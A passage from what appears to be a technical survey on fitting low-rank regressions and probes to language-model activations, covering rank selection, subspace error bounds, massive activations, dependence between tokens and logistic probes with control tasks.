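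Zheng, Jedra and Proutière (2026), in *Near-optimal Rank Adaptive Inference of High Dimensional Matrices*, ask which rank gives the smallest coefficient error. Each extra direction removes the square of its singular value in B from the error but adds estimation error that shrinks as the sample size n grows. The best rank therefore depends on B, n and the noise, and can be lower than the true rank even when the true rank is known.

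Simulations with 50 inputs, 50 outputs, 1,000 samples and a true rank of 10 compared a fit that used the true rank with adaptive methods that chose their own. When the singular values of the coefficient matrix B fell off slowly, the two approaches did about equally well. When the values fell off faster, the adaptive methods selected fewer than 10 directions and had lower error than the fit that used the true rank.

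Their own method fits least squares and discards every singular value of B̂ below a threshold of roughly

2σ(√p + √q) / √(n vₚ)

where vₚ is the smallest activation variance. Its error bound has an advantage over the one for the rank penalty, which multiplies the signal lost by truncation by the condition number. The experiments are less clear-cut than the paper's summary of them. With a condition number of 2,500, the new method had the lower average error at a true rank of 45, but the rank penalty had the lower average at a true rank of 10 (1.37 against 1.67, in units of 10⁻⁷ of the squared size of B). The new method's worst case was better at both ranks.

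The threshold is hard to use on activations because it depends on the smallest variance. If the largest variance is 1 and the condition number is a million, the threshold is about 660 in the running example. It would discard a direction whose coefficients have length 1, even if that direction lay in the highest-variance part of the activations and predicted the responses well.

### The rank of fine-tuning updates

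LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with little compute by freezing the existing weights and training a low-rank matrix to add to them. The rank is usually picked by convention or trial and error. *LoRA Fine-Tuning as Reduced-Rank Regression in Frozen-Feature Models* (Ma) shows that when only the final linear layer changes and the loss is squared error, LoRA is exactly reduced-rank regression, where X holds the activations entering that layer and Y holds what the original layer failed to predict. Rules for selecting the rank of B can then be used to choose the rank of the update.

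Ma tested four such rules on synthetic data with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and a true rank of 5. With 2,400 samples, the median selected rank was 5 for validation on held-out data, a singular value threshold and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), but 3 for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each free parameter, while BIC adds the logarithm of the number of response values, about 11.7 here.

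The difference would be larger with activations. In the running example, a fifth direction must explain about 0.17 units of variance to be counted under AIC and about 1.3 under BIC. The AIC threshold is safely above that example's noise level of 0.11. With as many responses as activation dimensions, however, the AIC threshold would be nearly equal to the noise level, and AIC would offer almost no protection against counting noise as a direction.

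Ma did not apply the rules to a real language model, but did compare fixed ranks on DistilBERT, a small transformer, using a news classification task. LoRA changed the four attention matrices in the last block, and the alternative was to train those matrices without a rank limit. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

| Labelled examples per class | No rank limit | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 |
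|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39.1 | 49.1 | 35.4 | 43.3 |
| 64 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 81.7 |
| 256 | 88.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.6 |

A low rank seems to help when data are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful, as the theory predicts. But the results for 16 examples go up and down with rank, which suggests that chance plays a large part. With 256 examples, the singular values of the unrestricted update fell by several orders of magnitude, yet a rank-16 update was still 3 percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted one, so a steep decline in singular values doesn't show that the small ones can be dropped.

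### Measuring the angle between two subspaces

Principal angles measure how far a fitted input subspace is from the true one, regardless of the axes chosen for each. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of U and Û are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of ÛᵀU. Two planes in three dimensions that meet along a line at 30° have principal angles of 0° and 30°.

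How far noise can tilt a subspace depends on the size of the noise and on the gap between the singular values inside the subspace and those outside it. Davis and Kahan proved this for eigenvectors in 1970, and Wedin for singular vectors in 1972. Their conditions mix true and estimated values, but *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives versions that require only a gap between the true values. For a single eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, the sine of the angle is at most twice the size of the error, measured by its largest singular value, divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 and the error rotates the eigenvectors by 5.7° without changing the eigenvalues, the error has size 0.2. The bound on the sine is then 2 × 0.2/2 = 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 11.5°, about twice the true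 angle.

For the r leading singular directions of a rectangular matrix, their bound is

‖sin Θ‖ ≤ 2√r (2d₁ + e) e / (dᵣ² − dᵣ₊₁²)

where e is the largest singular value of the error, and ‖sin Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared sines. For a matrix of rank exactly r, dᵣ₊₁ is zero. Yu and colleagues instead set its square to minus infinity, which would make the bound zero however large the error, so this must be a slip.

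Suppose half the variance of an average response in the running example is predictable and five directions contribute equally. XB then has five singular values of 1,000, and the noise has size 74. The formula gives 0.69, so no principal angle exceeds 43°. A simple form of Wedin's theorem in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) limits the sine to twice the noise divided by the gap, provided the noise is small enough. The sine is then at most 148/1,000, and the angle at most 8.5°.

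### Input directions are harder to recover than output directions

Both bounds apply equally to the two sides of the matrix, but the actual errors do not. A fitted output direction can tilt towards any of 100 dimensions, and the noise pushing it away has a length of about √100 = 10. A fitted input direction can tilt towards any of 4,096 dimensions, where the noise has a length of about 64. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) proves separate bounds for the two sides that reflect such differences. If the activations have equal variance in every direction, the largest of the five angles compares with the bounds as follows:

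| | Output directions | Input directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bound of Yu and colleagues | 43° | 43° |
| Simple form of Wedin's theorem | 8.5° | 8.5° |
| Typical angle with normal errors | 0.7° | 3.8° |

Unequal variances among the activation dimensions make the estimated input direction much less accurate. Suppose there is a single shared direction that explains one unit of variance, and its input direction has variance 1. With equal variances, the typical error is 16° for the input direction and about 2.6° for the output direction. If half the other activation dimensions instead have variance 0.01, their estimated coefficients become ten times as noisy, and the error of the input direction rises to about 64°. The output direction and the predictions are as accurate as before, because they depend on the activations only through Ŷ.

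A ridge penalty would suppress most of this noise, but also any real signal in the same low-variance dimensions. Zheng and colleagues show that part of the difficulty is unavoidable by proving a lower bound on the squared coefficient error of any method that also works for matrices close to the true B. The bound is proportional to σ²r/n times the larger of two quantities: p divided by the average of the r largest activation variances, and q divided by the average of the r smallest.

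### Why the span has no natural axes

Mixing the columns of U can leave B unchanged, so we can recover only their span from the data. Yu and colleagues therefore bound the distance between the true axes and the fitted axes after rotating the fitted ones to match as closely as possible.

We can choose axes by convention, but different conventions can give different answers. In the earlier example with coordinate variances of 1 and 9 and coefficients of 2 and 1, the singular value decomposition of B puts the first coordinate ahead of the second, and the decomposition of XB reverses the order. Neither order is more correct, and the two decompositions define "the leading direction" differently.

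Even with a fixed convention, an axis is stable only if its singular value differs enough from its neighbours'. Suppose two singular values of XB are 1,000 and 980. Wedin's theorem gives no useful bound on the first axis alone, because the noise of 74 is larger than the gap of 20. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) proves a sharper bound for random noise, which rarely pushes one axis directly towards the next. With normal errors, the first axis typically tilts towards the second by only about 2°. If the gap shrinks to 1, the two axes mix almost freely, although the plane they span is as stable as before.

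A safer way to interpret the subspace is to test directions chosen in advance. For example, a researcher can take a direction for verb tense from a separate dataset and measure its angle to the fitted subspace. This angle does not depend on which axes are used to describe the subspace.

### Checking the subspace on two halves of the data

We can estimate the error of the fitted input subspace without knowing the true one by splitting the texts into two halves, fitting each half separately and computing the principal angles between the two input subspaces. Each fit uses half the data, so its error is about √2 times that of the full fit. The two errors are independent, which adds another factor of √2 to the difference between the fits. For small angles, the two subspaces therefore differ by about twice the error of the full fit. In the example with five equal directions, the full fit has an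 error of 3.8°, so the halves would differ by up to about 7.6°.

The angles also provide a check on the rank. If B has five strong directions and both fits use eight, five of the angles should be small and the other three large, because the three extra directions in each fit come from noise, which differs between the halves.

Whether an angle is large depends on the activations. The smallest angle between two random five-dimensional subspaces is typically around 87° in a 4,096-dimensional space and around 70° in a 100-dimensional space. But noise in the fitted input directions concentrates in the activation dimensions with the lowest variance, which are the same in both halves of the data. If 20 dimensions contain most of this noise, the smallest angle between two subspaces of pure noise could be below 40°. Refitting both halves after shuffling the rows of Y gives a suitable baseline.

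Low-variance noise can also make two good fits look unrelated. In the example with a single shared direction and a 64° error, the two halves would have very different input directions even though their predictions largely agree. It therefore helps to also compare the column spaces of the two halves' prediction matrices, computed on the same held-out tokens. If the predictions agree but the input directions differ, the data support a shared low-rank signal but not a claim about which activation directions carry it.

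Fits to two halves of the data can give nearly identical subspaces that are both wrong, because a strong ridge or nuclear norm penalty pulls both fits towards high-variance directions. Repeating the comparison with a weaker penalty shows whether the agreement depends on the penalty's strength.

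## Where activations break the theorems' assumptions

Comparing fits to two halves of the data is informative only if the halves are independent, and the theorems about both estimators rely on similar conditions. Depending on the theorem, the activations must vary enough in every direction, the errors must be independent and have no extreme values, and the coefficient matrix B must have low or nearly low rank. Activations of trained language models fit all of these conditions poorly, which weakens claims about directions much more than it weakens predictions.

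### A few enormous dimensions

The rank penalty's prediction bound holds for any X. The nuclear norm's bound on coefficient error contains the factor v₁/vₚ², where v₁ and vₚ are the largest and smallest variances of the activations along any direction. In language models, v₁ can be very large and vₚ very small, which makes this factor very large.

The largest variances come mainly from massive activations, which are values far outside the normal range in a few dimensions for a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the fourth and fifth layers add them to the residual stream, and the last two layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Massive activations are produced by the feed-forward part of a layer, which multiplies pairs of linear projections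 of its input. For the affected tokens, the output in each affected dimension is roughly proportional to the square of the input's component along one direction. That direction is nearly the same for all these dimensions, so their values rise together in almost fixed ratios.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the effect on the covariance matrix. A single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. The paper summarises the whole spectrum by the participation ratio,

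(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The ratio is p if all p eigenvalues are equal and 1 if one direction has all the variance. It was 1.0 for Qwen, 1.5 for Llama and 43 for OLMo. A ratio of 1.5 implies that one direction has between 67% and 82% of the variance, at least twice the share of Llama's largest single dimension. This fits the finding that several dimensions rise together, since the outlier is then one direction spread over several coordinates.

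Which tokens a researcher records also matters. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded activations only at selected words within sentences. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, very few principal components explained 95% of the variance, but this was not true of Llama. The largest values were about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Massive activations affect few tokens, so the choice of words may explain why Llama's activations look less extreme here than in Reblitz-Richardson's data.

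Li and Subramani fitted linear probes with ridge regression to predict inflection, such as tense or number. Their accuracy in English stayed at about 90% to 100% in every layer, including those where the variance had collapsed, so the information was still linearly available in directions that make up a tiny share of the variance. But changing a word's inflection by adding a vector to the activation worked less well in the collapsed layers.

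### Directions with almost no variance

A participation ratio describes the largest eigenvalues of the activation covariance, but the coefficient bounds depend mostly on the smallest. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, proved that LayerNorm creates a direction with zero variance. LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates, rescales the result, multiplies coordinate i by a learned number γᵢ and adds a learned constant. Dividing each output coordinate by its γᵢ and summing the results gives the same total for every token, so the variance along (1/γ₁, …, 1/γₚ) is zero. The direction of least variance matched this prediction almost perfectly in all nine LayerNorm models they tested.

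So vₚ is zero for activations recorded after LayerNorm, and the nuclear norm theorem of Bunea and colleagues does not apply. Giraud's version still applies because it uses the smallest positive variance. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and so doesn't force any direction to have zero variance.

In the residual stream, Shirodkar and Narayanan found that none of the singular values of the layer outputs were exactly zero in 14 models, but some were very small. In Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest singular value of the activations was at most 28.4 at every layer, while the largest reached roughly 100,000. If both occur in the same layer, the condition number of the covariance matrix there is at least about 12 million. Computing the covariance matrix in single precision loses singular values below about 0.0003 times the largest. For three models with massive activations,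 running the network in a 16-bit format erased the smallest singular values even when the covariance matrix was in double precision. Converting activations to double precision before a fit is therefore not enough if the model produced them in 16 bits.

Shirodkar and Narayanan recommend at least 100 tokens per dimension for estimating the smallest eigenvalue, but had at most 85 in these residual-stream measurements. The running example, with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, has only 12.

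Published condition numbers can also depend more on a ridge penalty than on the activations. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports values below 400,000 at every layer after adding 0.001 to each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix estimated from 600 prompts. If the layers have more than 600 dimensions, as is likely, the smallest eigenvalue was zero before the addition. The reported values then show only that the largest eigenvalue was below 400, and adding 0.0001 instead would raise the condition number almost tenfold.

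### What a wide range of variances costs

Suppose the variances run from 100 down to 0.01. The factor v₁/vₚ² is then 100/0.01², or one million, compared with 1 when every direction has variance 1. The table shows how the bounds change for the running example with 100 responses, a B of rank 5 and unit noise, leaving out constants:

| Bound | All variances 1 | Variances from 100 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
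| Prediction per entry, rank penalty | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Prediction per entry, nuclear norm | 0.004 | 42 |
| Coefficients, rank penalty | 0.42 | 42 |
| Coefficients, nuclear norm | 0.42 | 420,000 |

If the five singular values of B are all 1, estimating B as zero gives a coefficient error of 5. Neither coefficient bound guarantees a smaller error.

The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension to variance 1. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, this raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 for Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 for Llama. But standardising doesn't remove correlations between dimensions. For example, the covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has equal variances but a condition number of 9. Standardising also leaves the predictions of a rank-penalised fit unchanged. No rescaling adds information about a direction that barely varies, so the large errors return when a researcher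 converts the coefficients back to the original units.

Different repairs can support opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether the direction for refusing a request overlaps with a subspace for moral content. After standardising, the overlap was 0.20, above the 0.10 for control directions. After removing the largest dimensions instead, it was 0.21, well below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. A claim about directions should therefore hold under both repairs.

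Standardising helps less at the last token of a prompt, where many probes read activations. The participation ratio there was between 8.6 and 14.7 in the three models. OLMo's ratio of 14.7 did not come from an outlier, since its largest dimension had only 0.2% of the variance, so standardising raised the ratio only to 20.3.

Another option is to divide each activation by its length. *ICA Lens* (2026) did this before independent component analysis, a different way of finding directions, and the fits usually converged in fewer iterations. RMSNorm does the same division on the input to each part of a layer, so the rescaled activations are closer to what the network uses. But the division is nonlinear, so a linear relation to the original activations may not be linear in the rescaled ones.

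Researchers may also be able to choose a model with smaller outliers. Sun and colleagues suppressed outliers by changing where the network normalises its activations, without making it worse at predicting text. OLMo-3 normalises the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, which may explain its small outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried a different change, giving small models a separate channel for their answer, but the outliers reappeared in that channel.

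### Tokens from the same document

With a fixed X, Bunea and colleagues need only the errors to be independent, so the activations can be as correlated as they like. The regression theorem of Negahban and Wainwright also requires independent rows of X. Their result for autoregressive models shows how dependence between rows can enter a bound. In such a model, each vector is a linear function of the previous one plus fresh noise:

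xₜ₊₁ = Bᵀxₜ + eₜ

The largest singular value of B is at most γ, which must be below 1 so that the influence of old noise dies out. For a B of rank r, the bound is

‖B̃ − B‖² ≤ C · [v₁ / (vₚ(1 − γ))]² · rp/n

If v₁ and vₚ stay the same, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by 100, so the same guarantee requires 100 times as many tokens. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 10,000. The theorem's penalty strength also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so the fit shrinks real directions more.

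The actual error can be much lower. In one dimension with no penalty, the estimate's large-sample variance is (1 − γ²)/n. This falls as γ approaches 1 because accumulated noise increases the predictor's variance. The autoregressive model also describes activations poorly, because attention lets a token's activation depend on every earlier token, not only the previous one.

The errors themselves may also be correlated. This is a more serious problem, and the autoregressive result does not cover it. Suppose the 50,000 tokens come from 100 documents of 500 tokens each, and the errors of any two tokens in a document have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because an annotator was lenient with some documents. For an activation direction that is constant within each document, such as one that tracks the topic, the variance of the estimated coefficient rises by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.1, or about 51.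 The estimate is then only as precise as one from roughly 980 independent tokens. The variance does not rise for a direction that varies independently from token to token.

Errors shared by tokens in the same document can also be mistaken for shared directions. If the activations linearly encode which document a token comes from, the fit reproduces the shared part of the errors. With 100 responses, this part has singular values of up to about 141. Roughly 37 of them exceed 74, the noise level for independent errors, so a rank penalty could select dozens of directions even if B were zero.

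Splitting the data by document prevents much of this. Each document goes entirely into the training set or the test set, whereas a random split of tokens would put neighbouring tokens in both. The data should also be split by document when choosing the rank or the penalty, and when comparing input subspaces from two halves of the data. A shuffled baseline should swap the responses of whole documents. Uncertainty estimates should come from resampling documents, preferably without replacement. Reblitz-Richardson used subsamples for the participation ratio because drawing the same row twice biases the ratio downwards.

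Documents also share words, so splitting by document still leaves some of the same words in both the training and test sets. Li and Subramani tested the effect of this overlap by giving each word form a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels. In early layers, linear probes identified a word's base form with 80% to 100% accuracy, but they were almost as accurate on the random labels. For inflection, they were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate than on the random labels. A probe for a property of words therefore needs training and test sets that share no words or documents.

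### When the residual is not noise

When the relation between X and Y is nonlinear, the rank-penalty theorem of Bunea and colleagues covers only the projection of the expected responses onto the column space of X. It still assumes that the responses differ from their expected values by independent noise.

Treating Y as an expected value plus random noise makes sense for brain recordings, which would differ if the same person heard the same words again. But running a network twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from rounding. When Y is a later layer, its expected value is Y itself, and there is no noise. Least squares then recovers the projection of Y exactly. The theorem does not limit the distance between that projection and Y, which is the nonlinear part of the relation, or the error on other texts.

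Suppose a later activation is the cube of an earlier one, and the earlier one takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The best linear coefficient is 3.4. The residuals are −2.4 at 1 and 1.2 at 2, with opposite signs at −1 and −2, so the earlier activation determines them. On texts where the earlier activation is always −1 or 1, the best coefficient is 1. The coefficient matrix B therefore depends on the texts as well as on the network, and collecting more texts like the first set only makes the estimate of 3.4 more precise.

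The standard formulas for uncertainty can also fail here. For n tokens drawn at random from these four values, the textbook variance of the estimated coefficient is 1.44/n, but the correct variance is 0.92/n, because the residuals are smaller where the activation is larger. If the residuals were larger there, the textbook formula would underestimate the variance. Weighting each squared residual by the squared activation corrects this.

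Choosing a rank is also harder without noise. A threshold based on the residual variance treats nonlinearity as noise, while a threshold of zero keeps every direction. An alternative that doesn't require a noise level is to choose the rank that best predicts the later layer on held-out documents. Testing on a different kind of text, such as code instead of news, shows whether the linear approximation holds more widely.

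The rank of a network's behaviour near one activation can also differ from its rank across many. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed local linear approximations to the layers of three large language models. Small changes to the residual stream became concentrated in a small fraction of its effective dimensions as they passed through the layers. A regression averages over many such local maps, and low-rank maps with different directions can have a high-rank average. For example, the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2.

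### Correlated responses and extreme values

The noise level of 74 is also correct only if errors in different responses are uncorrelated. Suppose the errors of any two of the 100 responses have a correlation of 0.1 on the same token, as when neighbouring electrodes pick up the same disturbance. The noise variance along the direction they share is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The largest singular value of the projected noise is about √(10.9 × 4,096), or 211, so a rank penalty with the usual threshold would count this shared noise as a real direction.

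Whitening Y with an estimate of the error covariance before the fit removes the problem if the estimate is good. A simpler check is to shuffle whole rows of Y, or whole documents if tokens are dependent. This breaks the link with X but preserves the correlations between responses, so the largest singular value of the shuffled fit gives a more realistic threshold.

Bunea and colleagues also assume that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Labels coded as 0 or 1 meet this condition because they are bounded, but the activations of a later layer may not. Suppose Y has 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions with variance 1, and one entry is 8,000, the size that Li and Subramani saw in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The square of that entry is 64 million, compared with 205 million for all the other entries together, so it makes up nearly a quarter of the total sum of squares used to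 fit the regression.

Extreme values in X cause a different problem. If one token has a value of 8,000 in a dimension that otherwise has variance 1, it contributes 99.9% of that dimension's sum of squares, and the estimated coefficient depends almost entirely on that token's response. The rank penalty's prediction bound still holds, since it holds for any X, but it averages the error over all tokens, so it is a poor guide to how well the fit describes ordinary ones.

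The Huber loss limits the influence of extreme responses because it equals the squared error for small residuals but grows only linearly beyond a chosen cutoff. If we apply it to the length of each token's residual vector rather than to each entry, the fit doesn't depend on how we rotate the response space. The loss is convex, so it works with a nuclear norm penalty. The only change to proximal gradient descent is that we shorten any residual vector longer than the cutoff to the cutoff length before computing the gradient. Reduced-rank regression no longer has a closed-form solution under this loss.

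The Huber loss does not protect against extreme values in X, because a token with such values can pull the fit so close to its own response that its residual stays below the cutoff. For massive activations, it is easier to omit the affected tokens, which often include the first token of a text. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens' representations are nearly constant after normalisation, so omitting them should lose little information about the text.

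### Low-rank activations do not imply a low-rank B

Several studies report that activations have low rank, but the coefficient matrix B can still have high rank. B can also have rank 1 when the activations vary equally in every direction.

Some measures of rank also depend heavily on outliers. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) measured the stable rank of the queries, keys and values that attention heads compute in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It was about 0.1% of the maximum for queries and keys and 0.5% for values. But one dominant direction is enough to produce a very low stable rank. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1,000 and 4,095 of 10 has a stable rank of 1.4, or 0.03% of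 its actual rank.

Activation variances often fall slowly past the first few directions. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) fitted the power law λⱼ ∝ j^(−α) to activation covariances at ranks between 100 and 800, in models with up to 3.57 billion parameters. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports that the share of directions needed to capture 80% of the variance drops sharply at an exponent of about 1.2, from at least half below it to less than 10% above it. The change is more gradual for an exact power law. With 4,096 dimensions, capturing 80% of the variance takes 64% of the directions at α = 0.5, 17% at α = 1 and 3% at α = 1.2.

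Word frequencies may be one source of this slow decay. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the covariance of token embeddings inherits the power law of token frequencies. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves that a nonlinear layer with random weights preserves the exponent up to a logarithmic correction. Trained layers could still change the exponent.

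### A power law in the model's outputs

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) tests for low rank without using activations. It uses a matrix with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the model's logit for that token after that beginning and continuation, meaning the token's log-probability up to a constant. If the matrix has rank d, d numbers computed from the beginning of a text are enough to predict the logits linearly for every continuation.

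The experiment used up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7B. The error of the best low-rank approximation, measured by how far its predicted token probabilities were from the model's, also followed a power law for ranks from 5 to 500, with no sudden drop that would identify a true rank.

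If the i-th singular value is proportional to i^(−α), the sum of the squared singular values stays finite as the matrix grows only when the exponent α is above 1/2. For large matrices, the rank needed for a given relative error then does not depend on matrix size. When α is below 1/2, the required rank grows in proportion to matrix size. OLMo-1B had an exponent of about 0.374 before training, so training seems to create the low-rank structure.

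An exponent of 0.536 is so close to 1/2 that the required rank can still be enormous. For an infinitely large matrix with this exponent, an approximation that leaves out only 10% of the sum of squared singular values would need a rank in the tens of trillions. With 10,000 singular values, a rank-500 approximation would leave out 24% at this exponent, compared with 58% at an exponent of 0.374.

Approximate low rank can still be useful. Golowich and colleagues expressed a new prompt as a weighted combination of other prompts, then generated a continuation using only the model's logits for those other prompts. Over 15 tokens, the total divergence from OLMo-1B's own predictions was 2.85, compared with 6.46 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Even when the other prompts were shuffled nonsense, the method's divergence was 4.95, lower than the checkpoint's 6.55.

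If B behaved like the logit matrix, Negahban and Wainwright's theorem for nearly low-rank matrices would help little. The theorem uses the sum of the singular values raised to a power a of at most 1, but when singular values decay with an exponent of 0.536, this sum stays bounded for large matrices only if a is above 1.87. The effective rank would also depend strongly on the sample size. If the singular values of XB followed this power law in the running example, with equal variances for signal and noise, 16 of the 100 directions would be above the noise level with 5,000 tokens, accounting for 69% of the signal, and all 100 would be above it with 50,000 tokens.

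### Many sparse features in one space

Concepts may also each have their own direction instead of sharing a few. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. This works because only a few features are active on any one token.

B can have high rank even when each token activates only a few features. Suppose 100 concepts have mutually perpendicular directions with equal variance, and each token activates three of them. B then has rank 100, and a rank-5 fit captures only 5% of the signal. A method for finding sparse features suits this case better than either estimator.

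Superposition also creates errors that are not noise, because they depend on which features tend to occur together. They can therefore change from one kind of text to another. If 50 other features with random directions are active in a 4,096-dimensional space, their combined effect on a reading along one feature's direction has a standard deviation of √(50/4,096), or about 11% of a feature's size.

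An experiment by Reblitz-Richardson suggests that how much of an effect a few directions capture depends on the behaviour being measured. Using 42 pairs of prompts for OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped only the part of the activation inside a moral-content subspace, and measured the effect as a share of the effect of swapping the whole activation. For moral judgements, the share was 0.05 with one direction, 0.46 with three, 0.59 with eight and 0.66 with 16. For refusals, it was 0.03, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.24. Three directions captured much of the effect on judgements, though adding more directions increased it further. Most of the effect on refusals came from outside the subspace.

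Plotting held-out error against rank is more informative than reporting a single rank. A steep drop followed by a flat line is evidence for a few shared directions, while a steady decline suggests a power law or many separate features. Comparing the curve with a sparse fit of similar size can help distinguish the last two.

| Assumption | What happens with activations | What fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
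| Enough variance in every direction | Massive activations and near-zero variances | Coefficient bounds and the nuclear norm's prediction bound | Standardise or divide by length, add ridge, and check that directions survive each repair |
| Errors independent between tokens | Tokens in a document can share errors | Noise level, rank and uncertainty estimates | Split, shuffle and resample by document, and separate repeated words |
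| Residuals are noise | A later layer is a fixed function of an earlier one | Guarantees for new texts and a fixed meaning for B | Select the rank on held-out documents and test on other kinds of text |
| Errors uncorrelated between responses | Responses can share disturbances | The threshold for counting directions | Transform Y by the error covariance, or set the threshold by shuffling rows |
| No extreme errors | A few entries can dominate the sum of squares | Bounds based on normal-like tails | Drop affected tokens, or use a Huber loss for extreme responses |
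| B has low or nearly low rank | Slow decay or many separate features are possible | A stable number of directions | Plot error against rank and compare with a sparse fit |

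## Low-rank probes for labelled concepts

The weight vectors of 100 separate probes, placed side by side, form a coefficient matrix B. The rank of B may indicate how many directions the concepts share, although the way the labels are coded can lower it and noise in the separate fits can raise it. The best-known studies of low-rank probes used logistic loss, for which reduced-rank regression has no exact formula.

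### How the number of labels limits the rank

B has one column per response, so its rank can't exceed the number of responses. A probe for five concepts therefore uses at most five directions, however the model represents the concepts. Finding five shared directions is informative only if there are many more than five concepts.

The limit is lower by one for mutually exclusive classes. Y has one column per class and a single 1 in each row, so every row sums to 0 after centring. Because B̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, the least-squares weight vectors also sum to zero. Each vector is therefore minus the sum of the others, and the rank is at most the number of classes minus one. Two classes give one direction, and 45 part-of-speech tags give at most 44. This constraint doesn't apply to separate yes/no labels, because a text can express several concepts or none.

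When probes are trained separately, noise usually gives the stacked weight matrix full rank, so a researcher has to decide which singular values to count. With logistic probes, a concept that is easy to separate also tends to get a longer weight vector, which gives it more influence over the leading singular vectors.

### What logistic loss changes

For mutually exclusive classes, a logistic probe computes one score per class, converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, and minimises the sum of −log(probability of the correct class) over the examples. If P holds the predicted probabilities, the gradient with respect to B is Xᵀ(P − Y). P depends on B nonlinearly, so no formula gives the best fit of a given rank. The usual method is to write B = UVᵀ, with r columns in each factor, and train both factors by gradient descent. Each rank needs a separate training run, and the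 directions of the rank-5 fit need not reappear in the rank-6 fit.

A logistic fit may also have no finite solution. Suppose a token with activation 1 has label 1 and a token with activation −1 has label 0. The loss for weight b is 2 log(1 + e^(−b)), which keeps falling as b grows. The same happens whenever a probe can separate the classes perfectly. With 4,096 activation dimensions, a probe can usually separate even random yes/no labels for up to about 8,000 tokens. A ridge or nuclear norm penalty keeps the weights from growing without bound, but a rank limit doesn't.

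Confident predictions also provide little information about the weights. In a yes/no probe with predicted probability P, each token contributes to the curvature of the loss in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99. A very accurate probe can therefore have poorly determined directions.

Logistic loss has an advantage over least squares when many classes lie along one direction. Suppose three equally common classes have activations −1, 0 and 1. Least squares on the 0/1 labels predicts 1/3 for the middle class everywhere. At activation 0 it also predicts 1/3 for the other two classes, and everywhere else it predicts more than 1/3 for one of them, so the middle class never has the highest score on its own. A softmax probe can separate all three classes using the same single direction, for example with weights −10, 0 and 10 and offsets 0, 5 and 0. The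 middle class then scores highest at 0, and the outer classes score highest at −1 and 1.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, note that adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves softmax probabilities unchanged. We can therefore subtract the average weight vector from each column of B, which leaves B with rank at most the number of classes minus one, as in least squares. Unless the columns already sum to zero, subtracting it also lowers the nuclear norm, so a nuclear norm penalty centres the columns automatically.

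### Rank limits and control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether accurate probes reveal linguistic structure or merely learn which word has which label. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, using about 40,000 sentences. They then built a control task, the kind of random-label test that Li and Subramani later used, by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. The table shows accuracy in percent:

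| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no added limit | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
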